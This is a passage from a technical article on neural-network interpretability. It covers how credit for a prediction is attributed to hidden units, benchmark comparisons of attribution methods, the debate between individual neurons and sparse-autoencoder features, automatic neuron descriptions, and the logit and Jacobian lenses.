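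In the two-unit network, removing a leaves an output of min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so its measured contribution is zero, as is b's. Removing both lowers the output by 1. Edin and colleagues compare this to a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot alone would have been fatal. Stopping one soldier wouldn't have saved the prisoner, but it would be wrong to conclude that neither was responsible. Real networks also have redundant units, and later components can compensate for a missing one (self-repair). Removing units in pairs would catch a case like a and b, but GPT-2 small has about 680 million pairs of neurons, even at a single token position.

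The Shapley value, which SHAP uses to divide an output among inputs, can also divide it among hidden units. With n units, the formula is

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

S runs over every set of units that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of units in S. v(S) is the output when the units in S have their actual activations and all others are at baseline. Suppose the units are switched from baseline to their actual activations one at a time, in random order. The fraction is the probability that the units switched before j are exactly those in S. In the two-unit network, if a is switched first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and b then adds nothing. If b is switched first, b adds 1 and a adds nothing. Each unit's average contribution is therefore 0.5. Shapley values always have the summation property.

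An exact calculation needs the output for all 2^n sets, which is more than a million runs for 20 units. Sampling random orders requires less computation, but each order takes n runs, and the estimates are noisy. Most of the sets also switch off a large, arbitrary group of units, so the average includes the network's behaviour in states that ordinary inputs would never produce.

Dividing credit can also leave an important function off a list of contributing units. If any one of 300 units could produce the full output alone, Shapley values and integrated gradients would credit each unit with 1/300 of the output, or about 0.33%. All 300 would fall below a cut-off of 0.5% of the output, like the one Arora and colleagues used for their capital-city question.

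### Which question each score answers

Suppose we replace the ceiling with a threshold, so that the output is max(0, a + b − 1). With a = b = 1 the output is still 1, but setting either unit to 0 now makes the output 0.

| Measure | Score with min(1, a + b) | Score with max(0, a + b − 1) | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 0 each | 1 each | Does the output respond to small changes in this unit? |
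| Ablating one unit | 0 each | 1 each | Would the output fall without this unit? |
| Ablating both | 1 together | 1 together | How much of the output depends on the pair? |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | How much of the rise from the baseline is due to this unit, if the layer moves together? |
| Shapley value | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | What is this unit's average effect over all orders of adding units? |

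Conductance also gives 0.5 in both networks, provided that a and b rise in step as the input changes.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can't distinguish a pair of units that back each other up from a pair that only works together, because they give the two units equal shares in both cases. The difference matters to someone who wants to stop a network from using snow to recognise wolves. Removing one of two snow units will do nothing if the other backs it up, but will be enough if the network needs both. Someone who just wants a list of what went into the label may be satisfied with equal shares.

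Edin and colleagues also argue that the choice between individual and joint effects depends on the causal question. For a single prediction, a sensible procedure is to shortlist units with a fast gradient-based method and then ablate them, both singly and in groups. If a unit receives a large share of the credit but ablating it alone has no effect, other units probably compensate for its loss.

### Contributions across 50,000 images

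Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) measured hidden-unit contributions on a much larger scale in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. Their method, CODEC, calculates contributions and then looks for groups of units that tend to contribute together. They applied it to ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes.

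Integrated gradients were calculated in ten steps for each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with the highest logit as the output to explain. The supplement derives a version that changes the input image and follows the hidden activations, which makes it mathematically the same as conductance. Each channel's contributions were summed over all locations in the image, producing a table for each layer with one row per channel and one column per image. Processing all 16 blocks took about 4.1 hours on one graphics card, or 293 milliseconds per image, compared with 93 milliseconds for a variant of activation times gradient.

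In every layer examined, contributions were sparser than activations: fewer channels accounted for most of the total. Sparsity was measured with the Hoyer index, which is 0 when all channels have equal values and 1 when only one channel is nonzero. Sparsity also increased with depth. Contributions are probably sparser than activations because a channel needs only a matching pattern in the image to be active, but must also affect the chosen logit to contribute. For example, a channel that detects edges will respond to a fence behind a panda, but the fence may not affect the "panda" logit.

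ResNet-50 uses ReLU, so its activations are never negative, but a channel's contribution can be. A highly active channel lowers the logit if its net effect through the later layers is negative, just as h3 lowers the output of the small network. The sign of a single weight is not enough to predict the direction of this effect, because a channel can raise the logit by suppressing another channel that lowers it. In ResNet-50's early layers, channels with large positive contributions at some locations also tended to have large negative ones at others, but this tendency weakened in later layers.

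The same team also removed dimensions from the residual stream in the later layers of ViT-B, an image transformer. Removing the dimensions whose activations were most closely associated with a class hurt the model's performance on other classes more than on that class, so the dimensions that best indicated the class seem to have worked against it. Choosing dimensions by contribution avoided this problem.

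To find groups of channels, Melander and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses its input as a combination of a few recurring patterns. They trained it on positive contributions only and called the patterns modes. They looked for the modes that best matched each class. For "black widow", they ablated 2% of channels, chosen from those with the most weight in the two best-matching modes. The network became much worse at recognising black widows but was largely unaffected on other classes. When they instead kept only the selected channels, the network could accurately classify black widows and nothing else.

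This is good evidence that contributions can locate channels that matter to a class. In tests across many classes, contribution modes identified such channels more reliably than activation modes did. However, the team drew the test images from the same validation images it used to match modes to classes, so the effect might be smaller on new photographs. The black widow result also describes the model as a whole, so it doesn't explain the model's prediction for any single photograph.

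The summation property can also fail for part of a layer. In ViT-B, the residual stream carries information past each MLP, so the contributions of one MLP's neurons don't add up to the output. Ablating an entire MLP in one block lowered performance by only about 10%.

### How the methods rank on a benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare such methods on the same tasks. The tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and working out who received an object, and the models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the methods score the connections between a model's attention heads and MLPs. The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring connections as a circuit, a part of the network that is supposed to produce the behaviour, and sets everything else to its values on a contrasting prompt. It then measures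 faithfulness, the share of the original logit difference that remains. It does this for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and summarises the results in two ways:

- CPR is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Higher is better.
- CMD is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1. Zero is best.

Edin and colleagues report average CPR over eleven combinations of model and task, and Arora and colleagues report average CMD for Llama 3.1.

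| Method | Average CPR | Average CMD, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Activation × gradient | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients, varying activations | 1.30 | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients, varying inputs | 1.56 | 0.10 |
| RelP | not reported | 0.08 |
| GIM | 2.13 | not reported |

Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, combines frozen normalization with a version of the half rule. It also changes the attention gradients so that they approximate the effect of altering several attention scores at once.

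GIM clearly scores highest on CPR. But a faithfulness above 1 means that the circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the full model does, usually because the circuit leaves out components that work against that answer. An explanation of why a model gave an answer should include those components. Mueller and colleagues suggest CMD for explaining the model's full procedure, and the best methods score similarly on that measure, with GIM performing about as well as integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues call RelP the best method on the benchmark, but its average for Llama 3.1 equals that of activation times gradient.

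Ablating connections one by one measures each effect exactly, but it does not always score best. It had the best baseline CPR for GPT-2 small on the task about who received an object (2.30), but for Qwen-2.5 0.5B it scored 1.21, below the 1.63 of both forms of integrated gradients. In a model that Mueller and colleagues had trained to contain a known circuit, exact ablation scored 0.28 at picking out the true connections, where guessing should score 0.5. The best form of integrated gradients scored 0.81. Mueller and colleagues give two possible reasons: they ran ablation on fewer examples because it was slow, and the effects of single ablations poorly predict the effect of ablating many connections at once.

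Averaging three gradient-based methods with one that learns which connections it can remove gave the best CPR in a public competition, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). The combination raised the GPT-2 small score to 2.43, though the team submitted results only for the two smallest models. *Matryoshka attribution* (September 2026) learns the scores themselves and reported results between 45.9% and 343.0% above the runner-up, depending on the model and benchmark. However, it has to train on each task, which makes it less convenient for explaining one unexpected answer. *CircuitKIT* (July 2026), a software toolkit, still recommends integrated gradients as the default and places RelP among its research methods.

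All these rankings are for circuits that have to work across many prompts of the same kind, and most concern whole heads and MLPs, so the best method for finding the neurons behind one answer could be different. Arad and colleagues describe a team that found some connections scored positive on certain prompts and negative on others from the same task. The team filtered out these unstable connections, one of several changes that together produced especially strong CMD scores. But someone explaining a single prediction might be looking for a connection that helps on most prompts and hurts on this one.

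## Choosing between neurons and learned features

These methods can score any hidden unit, so a person explaining a prediction also has to choose between the network's own neurons and the learned features of a second model. For several years, most researchers who wanted readable explanations of language models chose learned features. Several more recent studies give new reasons to use neurons.

### Why researchers turned away from neurons

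A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. A famous example in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret in two 2023 results that Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

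The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction (a pattern of activation spread across units) instead of its own unit. *Toy Models of Superposition*, published on the Transformer Circuits Thread in September 2022, used small artificial networks to study how polysemantic units arise.

Two units are enough to show the idea, if their activations can be negative. Suppose they have to represent three concepts, with these directions:

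- dog: (1, 0)
- car: (−0.5, 0.87)
- flower: (−0.5, −0.87)

A photograph of a dog produces the activations (1, 0). Each later unit detects one concept by multiplying each activation by the matching component of that concept's direction and adding the products. The result is 1 for dog and −0.5 for each of the other two concepts, and a ReLU turns the negative values into zeros. The later units therefore identify the dog correctly, although neither of the first two units has a single meaning. The first responds to all three concepts, and the second responds to cars and flowers with opposite signs.

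The arrangement fails when concepts appear together. A photograph with a dog and a car gives (0.5, 0.87), and the check returns only 0.5 for each. Superposition is therefore most useful for concepts that rarely occur together. A layer with thousands of units has room for far more directions that barely interfere with each other.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network uses superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is one explanation for the observed polysemanticity. A network could represent just two concepts in two units along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both units would respond to both concepts, even though the network has enough units to give each concept its own.

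### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If concepts correspond to directions, a second model can try to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a list of activations x, converts it into a longer list of learned-feature activations f, and tries to rebuild x from them:

- f = ReLU(E·(x − b) + c)
- x̂ = D·f + b

E, the encoder, has one row of weights for each learned feature, and D, the decoder, has one column for each. The constants b and c are biases. Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce

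loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so the SAE learns to rebuild each input from a small number of active features. A larger λ makes the features sparser and the reconstruction worse. Training also has to limit the length of D's columns, because otherwise it could shrink the penalty by making every feature activation tiny and every column huge. Many variants exist, including some that keep a fixed number of the largest features.

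An SAE could solve the dog, car and flower example by using the three directions as both the rows of E and the columns of D, and setting the biases to zero. The dog photograph gives f = (1, 0, 0), which rebuilds (1, 0) exactly. A reader sees one active feature, "dog", instead of two units with mixed meanings.

A transcoder uses almost the same equations for a different task. It reads the input of an MLP and tries to reproduce the MLP's output:

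- f = ReLU(E·x + c)
- ŷ = D·f + b
- loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ·Σ fᵢ

An SAE re-expresses the activations at one point in the network but does not show how the network computed them, so a researcher who wants to know why an SAE feature is active still has to trace back through the original neurons. A transcoder stands in for the whole MLP, so its features can replace the neurons. The direct influence of one transcoder feature on another in a later layer is also easy to calculate. Apart from normalization, it is the first feature's activation times a fixed weight, which is the dot product of the first feature's column of D and the second feature's row of E.

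### The costs of learned features

The first drawback of learned features is reconstruction error. For the photograph with a dog and a car, the SAE above produces f = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and rebuilds (0.25, 0.43), half of the real activations. The missing half is the error term. Researchers can add it back to keep the network's output unchanged, but it is a list of numbers with no description. If it contributes heavily to a prediction, much of that prediction goes unexplained.

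In 2024 this error was large. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting a single state-of-the-art SAE into the residual stream usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. A language model's loss is the average of −log(probability) for the token that actually comes next, so lower is better. Bushnaq complained that most papers reported the change in loss on an ordinary linear scale, which hid the damage because a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks no worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Leo Gao, who has worked on scaling up SAEs, basically agreed. Tracing a prediction through several layers requires several SAEs, which can add further error.

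Learned features can also split and absorb one another. A feature splits when a smaller SAE has a single "city" feature and a larger one has separate features for French, German and Spanish cities. Neither version is clearly right, so the units in an explanation depend on the chosen SAE size. Absorption is more misleading. Suppose an SAE has a "city" feature and a "Paris" feature. The sparsity penalty is lower when one feature is active instead of two, so training may build the city information into "Paris" and leave "city" inactive on the word "Paris". A reader of the explanation would then wrongly conclude that the model had not represented Paris as a city.

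Someone also has to train the SAEs. Those that Arora and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 8B are eight times as wide as its residual stream, with 32,768 features per layer. Each has about 270 million weights, so a set covering all 32 layers has about 8.6 billion, more than the language model itself. These SAEs are public, so anyone can reuse them for free. But explaining a newly trained model, or comparing many stages of one model's training, may require training new ones.

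### A grammar test of neurons and features

Arora and colleagues suspected that earlier comparisons had been biased against neurons. Those comparisons usually compared learned features with an MLP's outputs, each of which mixes the activations of many neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, an MLP has 14,336 neurons per layer, and its output at each token position is 4,096 numbers, each a weighted sum of all 14,336 activations.

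To test their suspicion, they looked for circuits behind subject-verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The test has four sentence patterns, each with a contrasting input that changes the number of the subject:

| Pattern | Input and verb | Contrasting input and verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple subject | "The parents" → are | "The parent" → is |
| Subject inside a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers" → like | "The athlete that the manager" → likes |
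| Relative clause after the subject | "The athlete that the managers like" → does | "The athletes that the managers like" → do |
| Prepositional phrase after the subject | "The secretaries near the cars" → have | "The secretary near the cars" → has |

For each pattern, Arora and colleagues scored every unit on 300 pairs of inputs with integrated gradients and kept the units with the highest scores as the circuit. They then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs. They measured m, the average logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one, while setting ablated units to their average activations. Two formulas summarise the result:

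faithfulness = (m with only the circuit left − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

completeness = (m with the circuit ablated − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

Suppose the full model scores the right verb 4 higher than the wrong one, and this margin falls to 0.5 when everything is ablated. If the circuit alone gives a margin of 3.65, its faithfulness is (3.65 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5) = 0.9. If ablating only the circuit leaves a margin of 0.85, its completeness is (0.85 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5) = 0.1. The ideal scores are 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

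The two-unit network with output min(1, a + b) shows why both faithfulness and completeness are necessary. A circuit containing only a has a perfect faithfulness of 1, because a alone produces the full output. This score doesn't show that b can also produce the full output alone. Because of b, ablating a changes nothing, so completeness is 1, the worst possible score for a circuit that should account for the whole output.

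Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP outputs. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the non-linear function applies to each neuron separately, which encourages training to align meaningful quantities with individual neurons. No such function applies to the MLP outputs, so a network could store the same information along different directions in the residual stream, and later weights could compensate.

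Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. That gap closed when the researchers scored the units with RelP. About 200 neurons, less than 0.05% of the model's 458,752 per token position, then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Neurons also did well when the researchers used a baseline of zero instead of a contrasting input. Further tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the result.

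This is strong evidence that earlier researchers gave up on neurons partly because they had measured the wrong quantities. However, the circuits come from hundreds of short template sentences, so the list of neurons for any one sentence could be different. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that a fairly thorough circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Even a small circuit could be hard to interpret, since each of the 200 neurons could respond to a dozen unrelated things.

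### Goodfire's case that neurons are readable

Nick Cammarata, who helped popularise the idea of polysemantic neurons, now thinks that he and others misread the evidence. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, Anthropic has backed Goodfire and OpenAI considered buying it. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the conclusion that people can understand AI models, so outside checks of its results are especially important.

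Cammarata describes his October 2026 essay as a working hypothesis. He now believes that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. He also revisits a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which information about cars seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They had interpreted this as superposition, but he says that no later neuron responds to that combination, so the network doesn't use the car information supposedly hidden there. He argues that InceptionV1's late layers were hard to interpret because of ordinary design faults. In a network with the same size and training data but later architectural improvements, he judges 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret, whereas he had once found almost none that were.

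In language models, he attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These meanings are connected, though someone who saw only the end result might call the neuron polysemantic.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, while 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on how far into the weaker activations one looks and on what counts as "one thing".

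The technical paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. On each forward pass, the researchers ablated the 92.2% of expert neurons with the weakest activations, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

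They then grouped each neuron's strong activations into modes, by which earlier units activated the neuron and which later units used its output. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Grouping by circuit matters for explaining single predictions. When a unit has several meanings, like the one for cats, foxes and cars, tracing the earlier units that activated it might show which meaning applied in that case.

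AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers tested these in three ways:

- **Detection:** Given a description, a judge model predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage with 95% accuracy, compared with random text.
- **Simulation:** Ablating a neuron damages the model's predictions. Activations simulated from its description repaired 73% of the damage that any simulation could have repaired, in the range where the neuron is highly active.
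- **Synthesis:** From the description, a model wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation test is the most convincing, because it checks the strength of the activation at each token and whether that strength affects the output. Detection is an easier test, because almost any description that mentions Colorado would separate passages about Colorado from random text, even one that leaves out whether the neuron also responds to Wyoming. All of this evidence is also best for strong activations, but a single prediction may depend on a weak activation with a large outgoing weight. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

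### How many neurons a model needs

The 92.2% figure comes from one model and excludes some neurons. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that Goodfire kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts but left untouched a shared expert that is active on every token. With the shared expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduces this to 12% for the same loss.

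The critique goes on to measure how many neurons 23 open models need on each token if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell:

| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
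|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

An explanation with 286,000 units is too long for anyone to read. It doesn't contradict the result of about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement, because the larger set preserves the model's predictions on general text, across all possible continuations, while the smaller set preserves only the difference between two forms of a verb, with everything else held at its average. A short list may therefore be enough to answer a narrow question about one output, but not to account for everything the model computed on that token.

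inneratom-ai also questions why expert neurons look so selective. In two mixture-of-experts models, the critic grouped the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent order in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens before measuring the neurons. The critic had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, so the result may not carry over.

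Bushnaq's complaint about SAEs applies here too. A 2.9% rise in loss could correspond to a much larger reduction in effective computing power, especially in a model whose loss is already low. Comparisons between neurons and learned features should use the same scale.

### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what polysemantic neurons contribute to the output, while most studies of these neurons look at what activates them.

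Whenever a neuron is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector, its outgoing weights, to the residual stream. The activation sets only the size and sign of that multiple. A neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active on prompts about a password-cracking tool and about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it raises the answer "John", because the tool is called John the Ripper. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs alone, and an automated description of what activates it didn't mention John.

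Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. At a 1% rate, about two neurons in a circuit of 200 would do this. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to compare neurons from different parts of a model. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

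This finding is probably the most useful of the recent ones for explaining a single prediction. Because the input is known, it matters less that the neuron would also be active on other inputs. It would be a more serious problem if a neuron added two unrelated concepts on the same input, but this appears to be rare. However, the finding only covers what individual neurons add, so combinations of neurons may still carry meanings that none of them has alone.

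In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used selected neurons for practical tasks. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. They usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than searches for keywords or similar text.

### The case against the return to neurons

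Cammarata's essay drew strong reactions. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes three critics:

- Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier.
- Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, objected that the essay gives outsiders an unrealistic view of a field that so far understands less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the leading models.
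- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture.

Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far. He said the work was not a full solution and that it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. He also promised technical results. The paper by Tigges and colleagues partly addresses Potts's criticism, since it provides measurements where the essay offered mainly examples and rough estimates. It does much less to address Hilton's, because even with an accurate description of every neuron, a researcher would still have to work out how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce an answer.

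There is also experimental evidence against basing explanations on neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compared neurons in AlexNet, an early image network, with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Explanations based on principal components reflected the network's function more fully and were easier to understand. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could attribute the result to the same kind of design faults, but that explanation would need testing.

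Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where there is much more need for compression, but not in MLP neurons. She argues that using superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the resulting errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. She also cites a method that splits a model's weights into working parts, which found fewer parts in the MLPs than there were neurons. If she is right, neurons are suitable units for explaining what an MLP computes, but explaining the residual stream still requires learned directions.

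For a single prediction, it makes sense to start with the neurons. They require no extra training and leave no error term, and at least on the grammar task they gave circuits as small as those from SAEs. If the highest-scoring neurons have no clear descriptions, or if the contribution is spread over thousands of them, a published SAE or transcoder for the same model may give a shorter explanation. That explanation should include the error term along with the features.

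Part of the dispute is over what it means for a unit to have one meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) lists several criteria that researchers use, including whether the unit is active on a coherent set of inputs and whether it plays a single causal role. The neuron that adds "John" seems to fail the first of these and meet the second. A single causal role is enough to explain why the model answered "John" to a question about the fourth Gospel, as long as the explanation also identifies what activated the neuron on that prompt.

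## Putting a hidden activation into words

A list of the neurons that contributed most to an answer explains the answer only if we know what each neuron stands for. We can look at the text that activates a neuron most strongly, or at the words that its activation makes the model more likely to produce. In 2026, researchers also trained language models to translate the residual stream at one token position into a few short paragraphs of English.

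### Descriptions based on strong activations

Writing descriptions by hand is too slow for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* presented GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in a GPT-2 model, though GPT-4 still did worse at the task than people. A year later, the research group Transluce described every MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and researchers still use its database. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, explain how they made it:

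1. Run the model on a large collection of chats and web text, and keep the passages where the neuron is most active. Strong negative activations get a separate list.
2. Give 10 to 20 of these passages to an explainer, a version of GPT-4o-mini trained for the task, which writes 25 candidate descriptions.
3. Give each candidate to a second model, the simulator, which has to predict the neuron's activation at every token of some new passages.
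4. Keep the candidate whose predictions correlate best with the real activations.

One neuron in the last layer was active in English, Russian and Italian passages with no obvious common subject. A candidate explanation about technical information and official documents scored 0.01, while one that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions had an average correlation score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's. The simulator was trained on machine-written descriptions, which could have favoured the automatic ones, so Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with a simulator that was not. The scores fell to 0.38 and 0.34, but the automatic descriptions still scored higher. Each automatic description cost about five cents. A correlation of 0.61 corresponds to only about 37% of the variation in a neuron's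 activation, so a typical description leaves out a lot.

### Scoring methods that miss bad descriptions

Some ways of scoring a description can't detect that it is too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with a neuron that responds only to pets and six test images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. They compare three scores:

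- Recall is the share of strongly activating images that fit the description.
- Precision is the share of images fitting the description that strongly activate the neuron.
- Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that do both, divided by the number that do at least one.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
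| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" a perfect score, and precision gives "dog" and "cat" perfect scores. Only IoU scores "pet" above the others. Researchers often check a description by showing people a neuron's top images and asking whether the description fits, but this measures only recall.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two sanity checks and applied them to 18 scoring methods. The missing labels test deletes a random half of a neuron's correct labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds labels to random inputs until the number of labels doubles, which imitates a description that is too broad. A method passes if its score drops noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in both tests.

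| Result | Scoring methods |
|---|---|
| Pass both tests | Correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU, area under the precision-recall curve |
| Fail to penalise broad descriptions | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUC, correlation on a sample weighted towards strong activations |
| Fail to penalise narrow descriptions | Precision, difference in mean activation, inverse AUC, inverse balanced accuracy |
| Fail both tests | Accuracy, rank correlation |

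The remaining methods either gave mixed results or were variants of these.

Most of the failures occur because neurons are rarely active. If a neuron is active on one input in 10,000, a description that fits twice as many inputs is still 99.99% accurate.

Adding wrong labels lowered the correlation for 99.9% of real neurons on random samples, but for only 60% when half of the sample consisted of strongly activating inputs. For the Transluce database, Choi and colleagues also weighted their samples towards strong activations, using 20 top passages and 5 random ones for each neuron. They included the random passages to penalise vague descriptions, but random text contains few near misses, which is also a weakness of Goodfire's detection test. A high score in the database is therefore weak evidence that a description is narrow enough.

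### When the activation in question is weak

Even an accurate description of a neuron's strongest activations may not fit a prediction that depends on a weaker one. Choi and colleagues noticed that neurons with high attribution scores sometimes had activations outside the range that the descriptions covered. They also found "Bible" neurons that were active on text with no connection to the Bible.

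Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on Bible verses and about 1 on lists of first names. Someone asks the model to name a football player, and the neuron's activation of 1 is enough to raise the logit of "John". The label "Bible verses" would suggest that the model had confused football with scripture. To get a label for this case, a researcher could instead describe passages where the neuron's activation is also about 1. Choi and colleagues say their pipeline would be easy to adapt to weaker activations.

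A single label for both of the neuron's uses probably wouldn't help much. *NeuronScope* (2026) criticises earlier methods for forcing one description on each neuron, which produces vague generalisations. The label "names and religious text" covers both kinds of passage, but a reader would still have to find out which kind mattered for the football question.

The neuron's effect on the output can help settle this. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, has a description method that shows the explainer the ten output tokens a unit promotes most, along with text that activates it. For the football question, seeing "John" on that list would be more informative than seeing any number of Bible verses that activate the neuron.

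### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

Researchers can also read the whole residual stream in terms of output tokens. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, takes the stream after a middle layer and applies the model's final weights to it, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here h is the list of numbers in the stream at one token position, norm is the normalization step, and W is the final set of weights. The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary. If "Paris" already ranks first halfway through the model, the later layers may add little to that prediction.

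The logit lens works only if the middle layers store a concept in the same direction the final weights use. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports earlier findings that the method is unreliable in early layers, favours certain tokens, and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

Suppose, for example, that the stream has only two numbers, and the final weights use the first as the score for "spider" and the second as the score for "lamp". A middle layer represents a spider as (0, 2), and later layers move the second number into the first position. If we ignore normalization, the logit lens wrongly gives "lamp" a score of 2 and "spider" a score of 0 at the middle layer. To correct this, we need to apply the effect of the later layers first, which turns (0, 2) into (2, 0).

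The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates that effect. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it at Anthropic. A Jacobian is a table of gradients. Here it records how much each number in the final stream would change if each number in the earlier stream changed slightly. The lens averages these tables:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

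J-lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

The average covers 1,000 prompts, every position t, and every position t′ from t onward. Each layer has its own J. Replacing J with the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, gives the logit lens.

Because the lens includes later positions, it can detect words that the model may use further on, as well as its next token. Averaging over prompts separates a general tendency to produce a word from the way one prompt happens to use it. The reading of a single case therefore relies on information about the model as a whole, as a neuron's description does.

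### Evidence for the Jacobian lens

In one test, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens also gives each token a direction in the stream. When they swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* lets users try the spider question on Qwen, an open model.

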